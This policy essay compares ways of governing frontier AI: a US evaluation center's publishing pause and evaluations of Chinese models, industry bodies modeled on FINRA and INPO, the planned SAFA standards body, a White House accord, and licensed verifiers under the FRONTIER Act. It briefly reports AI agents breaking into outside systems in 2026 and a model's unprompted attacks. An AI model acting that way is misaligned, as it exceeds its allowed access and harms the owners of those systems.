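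The AP wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad. NIST's list includes assessments of three Chinese models published after the June pause: GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, and GLM-5.3 later. It also includes the October guidance on AI incidents and a draft on measuring uplift. The list has no report devoted to an American model since the center's joint tests with Britain in late 2024, although the reports on Chinese models include American ones for comparison.

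So the pause seems to have applied to findings about American models, or at least it didn't hold for Chinese ones. An innocent explanation is that anyone can download GLM-5.2, while an American developer shares an unreleased model in confidence, and a report on its weaknesses might help attackers. But UK AISI works under similar conditions and still publishes unflattering results about American models. Whatever the motive, readers who rely on the center's public reports will learn much more about the faults of Chinese models than of American ones.

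Some of this is deliberate policy. Under the AI Action Plan, NIST is to publish, where appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". NIST's presentation lists no matching instruction for American models and talking points. Even Budd, who defended the center's freedom to publish, valued its reports partly because they help businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

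### Are the scores themselves biased?

A center can choose its subjects for political reasons and still test them fairly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is detailed enough for readers to check its fairness. Z.ai had said that its model fell roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. The center disagreed, and rated the model's overall ability as on par with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Some of the scores in the assessment, in percent, were as follows.

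| Test | Who wrote it | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | The center; private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing reported software faults | OpenAI; public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| ExploitBench: turning a known flaw into an attack | Carnegie Mellon researchers; public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | Academic researchers; public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
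| OTIS-AIME 2025: school competition mathematics | The center; public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The Chinese model is about level with Opus 4.8 on science and mathematics. It falls well behind on PortBench, which outsiders can't run because the center keeps it private, and on ExploitBench, which is public. A large gap on PortBench alone would look suspicious.

The center uses item response theory, a method from school examinations, to turn scores like these into a lag in months. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A rise of about 2.3 in θ therefore multiplies the odds of success, e^(θ−δ), by ten, and the center plots that rise as 400 points. It compares a Chinese model with the American models of similar ability. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, put the model about eight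 months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

This method describes a model with a single number, which doesn't suit GLM-5.2 very well because the model is close to the best in mathematics and much weaker at rewriting programs. The size of the lag therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and the center chose the 15 it used. A mix with more mathematics would probably give a shorter lag. *GLM 5.2*, a page on the website of the independent evaluator Vals AI, ranks the model third of 60 on one benchmark and 72nd of 122 on another.

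The choice of settings deserves more criticism. The center switched off the American developers' outer safety filters when it measured ability, so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores, and switched them back on when it measured safeguards. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model, had no such filters in either test, because people who download it get none. Each decision is defensible, and the center discloses both. Together, though, they compare GLM-5.2 with American models at their most capable in one test and at their safest in the other, a combination no ordinary customer can buy. The center also didn't test Z.ai's own online service, and says that results there might differ.

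Other parts of the evaluation suggest that the center tried to treat GLM-5.2 fairly. It used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, without which the scores were 5–10% lower. It reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that none of the publicly known attacks it tried could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. The center could have left all of this out if it had wanted to make the model look bad. It admits that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts and token limits, but this applies to American models too.

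Outside results mostly agree with the center's ranking. The center called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* also ranked it first among open models. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, found it competitive at detecting vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. The center tested the harder task of building a working attack, so these findings don't contradict its results.

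The center's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek found that the models lagged American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on cost, although the DeepLearning.AI article cites estimates that the model offers abilities similar to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 for as little as a quarter of the cost. One omission proves little. Price also has little to do with safety, but that was equally a reason to leave it out of the DeepSeek evaluation.

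The center and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The institutes warn that their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

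That warning is worth taking seriously, because GLM-5.2 scored 24% on a benchmark in the joint assessment and 21.4% on the same benchmark in the center's own report that month. The difference is nearly three times the center's stated standard error, though it is much too small to explain the gap between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. A second government's involvement adds some credibility, since UK AISI has its own reputation to protect, but officials in Beijing would hardly see a close American ally as an independent check.

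The scores look honest, but the choice of subjects and some of the comparisons are biased. This is a bigger problem for a standards body than it would be for a testing laboratory, because writing a standard mostly means choosing what to measure and what to compare it with.

### Gadinis's alternative

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that no reform of a federal agency can solve this. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. The title refers to a post in which the president wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Senators and the Treasury have proposed several kinds of AI regulator, and the president could fire the person in charge of any of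 them.

Gadinis would build on what the companies already do. They publish safety frameworks and system cards, and let some outsiders test their models. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies can't provide an independent check that they followed their own procedures, so Gadinis wants a written standard and a corps of auditors, modeled on accounting.

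Professional accounting bodies set up the International Accounting Standards Committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. Then the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 a new structure separated the people who write the standards from the industry that pays for them. The writers work full-time, give up their ties to firms, and draw salaries from a foundation they don't control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators from several jurisdictions has had one power, a veto over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

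This is a serious answer to political control, because a president can't dismiss the board or order it to stop publishing. But in Gadinis's history, the club reformed only after a government agency refused to accept its rules. Somebody would have to do the same for AI, and if Gadinis is right about the Supreme Court, an American agency that did so would also answer to the president. A president who disliked the board's standards could tell agencies not to recognize them. A purely American board would lack the partial protection that the accounting board gets from having regulators in several countries share the veto.

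Time is another problem, since the accounting club took 28 years to become independent. And the procedures that Gadinis wants to build on didn't stop several companies' agents from breaking into outside systems in the summer of 2026. Gadinis could fairly answer that this failure is why outsiders need to inspect the procedures.

### Replies from the center's defenders

The AP reported that some people think moving closer to the White House could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit, because the center's tests of Anthropic's model seem to have counted for little in June, when it was well outside the White House. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department prompted the October move.

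Britain offers some support for the idea that an institute gains influence by being close to government. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer, the British institute is more influential across government than the American one. UK AISI has still kept publishing, so closeness to power doesn't have to silence an institute, although an adviser who is present when ministers make a decision may find it harder to criticize. Testers who want officials to act on their warnings may find the influence worth that risk. The risk is harder to justify for a standard-setter, which needs the trust of people outside that government.

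Defenders also point out that the technical staff have kept working. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before, and many people in Washington rate its technical talent very highly. The October guidance on incidents supports this. But outsiders can't check the quality of unpublished tests, and an institute's credibility shouldn't depend on which officials stay.

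A statute could protect the center and require it to publish, and a bill before Congress would provide one. The publishing requirement may matter more than protecting the director, since the courts have limited how far Congress can shield officials from dismissal.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess models independently, while NIST publishes the criteria for trusted partners. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' fees. But they are funded through government contracts, mainly from the Defense Department, so the plan would protect against pressure from companies better than against pressure from the White House. It would at least put a second technical opinion on record, so any official who ignored it would do so knowingly.

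### Is the problem only American?

UK AISI has no founding law either. It is part of a government department, so ministers can rename it, change its remit or close it without asking Parliament. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a planned AI bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, but no such law has followed.

Ministers used this freedom in February 2025, when they renamed the institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as crime and threats to national security. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as Oduro notes. This may have been a sensible use of a limited budget, but a minister made the choice alone. In the same announcement, the government presented a new partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so Britain's government is also a promoter and customer of AI.

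*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI, including UK AISI, against tests from political theory. One test is resilience, which includes having no single point of failure. Across the six, resilience seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed than legitimacy did. Rost was the only rater and offers the ratings as hypotheses. If they hold up, a founding law would be worth having in Britain as well as in America, because a minister who can redirect UK AISI alone is a single point of failure.

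The British government has fewer national champions to protect than the American one, because most frontier developers are American and Google owns the London-based DeepMind. Staying neutral is harder for UK AISI when it has bad news about a company that ministers are courting. It has already passed a mild version of that test, publishing its findings about GPT-6 Astra's unprompted attacks even though the government had signed a partnership with OpenAI in July 2025.

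## The case for an industry-funded body under government supervision

A government institute depends on whoever is in office, and the American one has very little money. AI companies have plenty of money and employ most of the people who understand the models, but few people would trust them to assess their own safety. One compromise is to have the industry pay for a body that writes and enforces the rules, and give a government agency power over it. American stockbrokers have been regulated this way since 1939.

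### How the brokers' regulator works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. It also monitors daily trading for manipulation and licenses the people who sell securities, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Fees from its more than 3,000 member firms provide most of its annual budget of over $1 billion.

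Suppose FINRA wants a new rule on how brokers describe risky funds to their customers. Its staff draft the rule, its board approves it, and FINRA files it with the SEC, the federal agency that supervises FINRA. The SEC publishes the rule, takes comments, and approves or rejects it, which can take up to 240 days if people object. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

Once the rule is in force, FINRA's examiners visit firms and read their records. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm that breaks the rule, and the firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the public to belong to FINRA.

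The SEC's supervision has made a difference. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz studied Nasdaq, a stock market that FINRA's predecessor then owned. They found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at customers' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had let dealers influence it and had failed to police them. The SEC made the organization spend $100 million on better enforcement and give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

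Christie and Schultz could catch the dealers because the quotes were public, and the SEC could act because it had power over the association. A body that tested AI models confidentially, without a government agency supervising it, would lack both protections.

### From Hassabis's essay to the Standards Authority

In July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, asked the United States to set up a standards body modeled on FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and any organization whose model scored above certain thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". At first, labs would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, every frontier model, domestic or foreign, would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the US market.

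The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would design the first tests with the labs and later write its own, which the labs would not see in advance. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger grew serious.

Hassabis would make only the model tests compulsory. The body would encourage labs to vet key staff, protect their systems from intruders and spend enough on safety research. A best-in-class standard for how a company runs itself would therefore stay voluntary, even in the final stage.

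Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan (carried by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger part in setting safety standards. The plan was meant to please banks worried about AI-assisted hacking and developers tired of improvised government orders. It left open who would pay, which tests the regulator would run and what the SEC would do.

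The SEC is an odd choice of supervisor, since its expertise is in securities. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, explains the choice by saying that no other federal agency has explicit legal power to delegate to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them. That claim is too strong, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a self-regulator for futures brokers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves the reliability standards that a private body writes for the electric grid. Congress could pick an agency that knows more about computer security than the SEC does.

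The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the companies' discussions began before Dario Amodei's public call for coordination on 12 September. On 24 September the same outlet reported that the companies planned to open a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

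Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted government supervision. Earlier that month, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were still arguing in Europe for industry-led rules alongside government oversight, according to *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026). *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of how the plan for a US regulator stalled. The White House had drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, and the order stalled. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

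SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors, and turn the companies' past safety promises into specific practices. Turning promises into practices could produce a best-in-class standard if SAFA took the strictest promise on each subject and held everyone to it. A standard that included only what all three founders already do would not require them to improve.

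The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought the government's center lacked the resources to keep up and wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to the center's work.

Candidates under discussion for senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs the evaluator METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The companies had not approached everyone on the list, but they had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz before advising the White House on AI until June 2026. Those connections would be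 useful in Washington but would make it harder to present SAFA as neutral.

| | Hassabis's proposal | Treasury plan | SAFA, as of late September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Mostly from industry | Not settled | Not announced |
| Board | To include independent experts and open-source representatives | Not settled | Not settled |
| Powers | Voluntary review at first; later a compulsory test for the US market; could coordinate a slowdown | Vetting of models, with details not settled | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors; no enforcement powers set out |
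| Supervisor | The federal government, with no agency named | The SEC | None |

### The White House accord

The six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September, five days after the SAFA report. The accord asks for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). First, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and make sure they don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator should check it too. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

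This is a sensible structure, and the summer's incidents suggest that several signatories needed it. But the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal requirement, and no agency is responsible for checking whether a company's auditor is competent. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks welcomed it as companies "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg and Huang signed the accord after opposing a new regulator, so they presumably did not expect it to constrain them much.

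The accord set no timetable. In December the White House added one and asked the companies to hire auditors by the end of that month, but SAFA, which would decide what qualifies an auditor, may not open until 2027.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023 for a similar purpose. OpenAI is also helping to build the Appia Foundation, which will write detailed criteria for assessing AI systems (OpenAI, *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*). With several groups writing standards, a company could choose whichever standard suited it best.

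### Why companies might police one another well

The companies have the expertise. An engineer who has spent a year trying to keep an agent inside its test environment knows which safeguards failed, and most such engineers work for developers. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, grants this in the abstract of a paper on delegating AI regulation (reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Frazier adds that government rule-making is either too slow for AI or arbitrary, and that public institutions are poorly suited to the research needed for better tests.

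They also have the money. Each of the large developers could match the American center's budget without noticing.

A private body could also move faster, although supervision would slow it somewhat. If the SEC took 240 days to approve each change, a body that revised its tests every quarter would finish two more revisions before the first was approved. To avoid this delay, the supervisor would have to approve the procedure for changing tests, not each individual question.

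Political feasibility no longer looks like the advantage it once did. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* argued that Republican opposition and industry lobbying would block a licensing law in Congress, while a self-regulatory body might be acceptable. City Journal likewise called self-regulation the path with "the best prospect for sensible measures". The reaction to Hassabis's essay seemed to confirm this. Kahn lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Altman and Musk among those who praised it, and even Sacks, who usually opposes anything like licensing, saw merit in it. Yet the supervised version stalled within about two months, and only the part that needed nobody's permission survived.

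One argument for such a body is that companies in a dangerous industry share a reputation. After one firm's accident, the public and the government may turn against all of them, so each firm has a reason to care how carefully its rivals work. The nuclear power and chemical industries have both tested this idea.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other utilities realized that a second accident anywhere in the country could close their own plants, and by the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this predicament.

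About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. The team compares the plant with the industry's best practice, which is well above what the government requires, and INPO rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but reveals them to the industry's chief executives when they meet, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face peers who know it.

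Safety improved a great deal. Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one by the early 1990s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

Embarrassment wasn't always enough to make a plant's owner improve. INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, but its owner changed little. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president soon left. The utilities' mutual insurer gives INPO further leverage by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Still, INPO and the NRC both failed to notice acid eating through the reactor lid at Ohio's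 Davis-Besse plant before workers found the hole in 2002.

INPO is the best precedent for SAFA's supporters because it is an industry body that sets a best-in-class standard. But the NRC could close a plant, and no agency has a comparable legal power over AI training. Most utilities in the 1980s also had regional monopolies, so they could share their best procedures with each other without losing customers. By contrast, when Anthropic took its newest models offline in June, its customers could go to OpenAI, so a developer may hope to profit from a rival's accident even if it also fears one.

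Copying INPO's secrecy would also be a problem for an AI standards body. Confidential ratings make operators more candid, but they give the public and foreign governments no reason to believe that a plant is safe. The NRC's separate inspections provide some of that assurance.

### Chemicals: promises without penalties

In December 1984 a leak from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on subjects such as pollution and plant safety. Every member had to adopt the codes, but through the 1990s the association did not require outside checks or punish members for falling short.

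Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, both members and nonmembers, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the emissions that factories must report to the Environmental Protection Agency by each chemical's toxicity. They then scored each firm by how far its factories' emissions were above or below the estimated norm for their size and line of business. Responsible Care did not speed up improvement, and its members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

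Firms chose whether to join the association, so its members might have improved more slowly anyway. In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the program. In a companion study, however, they found that Responsible Care cut accidents by roughly 70%.

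The two results make sense together. An explosion stops production, makes the news and hurts the whole industry, so a firm has its own reasons to follow the code on plant safety. Extra pollution mostly hurts neighbors, who may never notice it. By this logic, an AI body without penalties might prevent dramatic incidents quite well, such as agents breaking into a stranger's computers. It would probably do worse where outsiders can't see the failure, for example when a company runs a risky model internally or shortens its tests to meet a launch date.

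### FINRA's own record

Many critics of the plan think FINRA is a poor model even for finance. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the firms that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations".

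FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG found at least 13 firms it thought deserved the label. SLCG advises lawyers who work on securities disputes, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers, but FINRA's failure to label even one firm is still hard to defend.

An AI body would find it harder to expel a member than FINRA does, because it would depend more on each member's fees. FINRA can expel a small brokerage and lose very little revenue. There are only about five frontier developers, and if SAFA's three founders split its costs equally, expelling one would remove a third of its budget.

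Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission now at the Brookings Institution, wants some way to ensure that AI labs make decisions in the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). An earlier Brookings article he co-wrote, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, called for an enforceable agreement on uniform standards, warning that without one some companies will cut corners and leave society with the consequences. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, also reject exclusively industry-led rules and want civil society represented.

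Hassabis could accept most of this criticism. FINRA's rules are enforceable, and a law could make an AI body's rules enforceable too and require outsiders on its board. The criticism is much more damaging to SAFA and the accord, which are not backed by law.

According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, as Hassabis proposed, but wanted a precise plan for making it mandatory. Hassabis wrote that compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests had been shown to work, but didn't say who would decide that or by when. A developer that expected to fail would have a reason to say the tests weren't ready.

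### Small firms and open-weight developers

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a cartel. He says the need for guardrails isn't in dispute, but he objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect, The Straits Times reported. Some people in the industry have the same worry about SAFA, particularly on behalf of developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

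Hassabis proposes exempting every model below the frontier, so startups and universities would owe the body nothing. SAFA's planners don't expect to cover Meta or most open-weight developers in the first round either. Exempting small firms would spare them considerable expense, but it creates a safety problem because Hassabis wants the thresholds updated as AI improves. If they rise with the leading models, a cheap model released in 2027 could have the hacking skills that alarmed Washington in 2026 and still be exempt. The threshold should depend on what a model can do, even if that eventually brings in small firms, and the body could then charge according to revenue.

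Open-weight models pose another difficulty, because labs would have to work with Hassabis's body to repair serious vulnerabilities found after release. OpenAI can do that on its own servers, but the maker of an open-weight model can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A strict standard would therefore require more testing of open models before release. There would be good reason for the extra testing, but it would also help the three closed-model companies that wrote the standard. The open-source representatives Hassabis proposed for the board could at least say when the requirement had come to protect those companies more than it improved safety.

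### Antitrust

Rivals who meet to agree on rules also risk violating the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are usually lenient about technical standards because customers benefit from them, but much less so when competitors agree to hold back their products.

On 18 September 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements are fairly weak evidence of one, since rivals can reach the same opinion separately. A joint body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would be much stronger evidence of an agreement.

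Two weeks earlier, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had called on all frontier labs to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development. The companies are therefore under political pressure to make an agreement while customers who believe one already exists are suing them.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Regulators could also publish guidance on what rivals may agree to. Such guidance would probably be enough to protect shared test methods and incident reports, but it would do little to protect an agreement to slow AI development.

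Setting even an ordinary standard can break the law if one side rigs the process. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a fire-safety association might approve plastic conduit in its model code. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association and vote, and the plastic proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the largest of these makers. An open-weight developer that SAFA shut out might bring a similar case.

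Government supervision offers some protection from antitrust liability. In several securities cases, courts have held that antitrust law does not apply to conduct the SEC actively oversees. A 2004 law also limits the damages standards bodies can face if their process is open and balances different interests. SAFA would have no supervisor, and its three founders, all from one side of the market, would provide little balance.

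### What the Constitution allows

Frazier warns that advocates of self-regulation may overlook its "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers". The main barrier is that Congress may not give a private group power to govern its competitors. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set hours and wages for the rest. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which private coal boards proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision.

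Courts still apply this distinction. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a law that let a private authority regulate horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the commission that power within weeks. In 2024 another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

If an AI body could keep a model off the market, a federal agency would probably need the power to overrule it and rewrite its tests. The agency would need enough expertise to use that power sensibly, and the government's shortage of that expertise was a main reason for delegating. If Gadinis is right about the Supreme Court's recent decision, the head of the agency would also answer to the president, so a supervised body couldn't fully escape the political control that has troubled the government's own center.

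An industry-funded body could still be harder for a president to pressure. The White House can tell officials at the center to stop publishing reports with little public explanation. To change a private body's rule, it would have to work through the supervising agency, which in FINRA's case must publish its proposal and take comments. A determined president could still interfere, but the public would be able to see it.

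The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) avoids the constitutional problem because it has no government power to misuse. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces minimum rules, and INPO pushes its members well above them. Frontier AI could be governed the same way, with an agency enforcing a short list of minimum requirements and an industry body setting a more demanding standard. AI companies are building the industry body, but Congress has not passed the minimum requirements.

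### Conditions for a body worth trusting

Nguyen and colleagues think a body that reports to the SEC could be reasonable if its designers get several things right at the start. They would split its work into three parts with separate funding. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds benchmarks. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, pairing RAND's defense researchers with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

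This is stricter than FINRA's approach, which relies on a board with more public members than industry members. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority is enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. Their own candidates also have conflicts. RAND gets most of its income from the federal government, and the Center for Democracy & Technology accepts donations from large technology companies. Pairing them makes some sense because they depend on different funders.

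Each company would also sign a single multiyear agreement to provide both money and access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either one after a bad result. A small group with security clearances would give the testers intelligence about threats but would not write the tests. The body would publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and classify only the most dangerous details. Its designers should settle these disclosure rules before the first alarming result, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set a limit.

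Finally, the body should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring, since a one-time certificate for a single model soon goes out of date. It should acknowledge that its early results are provisional, and reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. Foreign governments would have more reason to accept an American test if they had helped design it. Kahn suggests they might come to rely on it anyway, as many drug regulators rely on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the FDA is a public body with its own legal powers.

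SAFA could meet some of these conditions before it opens. Its founders could sign multiyear access agreements that cover their internal models, and they could offer seats to Britain or Japan. Funding the specifications is harder, because Nguyen and colleagues want them to be free of AI companies' financial influence but don't say who else would pay.

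## The case for licensed private verifiers

A government institute and an industry body share the weakness that everyone has to rely on a single organization. Supporters of licensed private verifiers would instead have the government decide what results it wants, then license several competing private bodies to check whether developers achieve them. If one verifier was careless or too friendly with a client, the government could withdraw its license and the others would keep working. American legislators call such a verifier an independent verification organization.

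### Where the idea comes from

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). They used the example of commercial drones, where an attacker can cause the software to misread its visual input. A government might set a maximum accident rate and license private regulators to achieve it. Every drone company would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would write the detailed rules and compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the target. A regulator would lose its license if its customers' drones kept crashing.

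In this scheme, officials don't need to understand drone software, because they can count crashes. The scheme fits frontier AI less well because the legislation in Illinois and before Congress concerns catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. Comparing verifiers by how many such incidents their clients cause would mean waiting for enough of them to happen, so officials would have to judge verifiers by their methods instead. That would require much of the expertise that regulatory markets were supposed to make unnecessary for officials.

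The nonprofit Fathom took the idea to state legislatures and was the outside sponsor of California's SB 813. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the bill's first version had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured somebody, a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature later removed that presumption. Fathom (2026) has also welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act as a way to build a "competitive marketplace of independent verifiers".

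### One check, step by step

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a fuller procedure than any of the state laws.

Suppose a group of security engineers wants to become a verifier. They apply to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security with a plan that describes their benchmarks and methods, their qualifications, and how they will keep up as models change. The Under Secretary may license them only after finding that they are independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate.

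"Very large" developers then hire the licensed verifiers. A company falls into this class if it had revenue of more than $5 billion over the previous three years and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier judges whether the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and repairs are good enough, including for models used only internally. This is more demanding than checking that the company followed its framework.

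The developer must give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request. It may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the verifier has to report any serious limit on what it could see.

At least every six months, the verifier sends its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't withhold a bad report. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix, and the verifier has another seven to say whether the plan is enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order and up to 90 with a final one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

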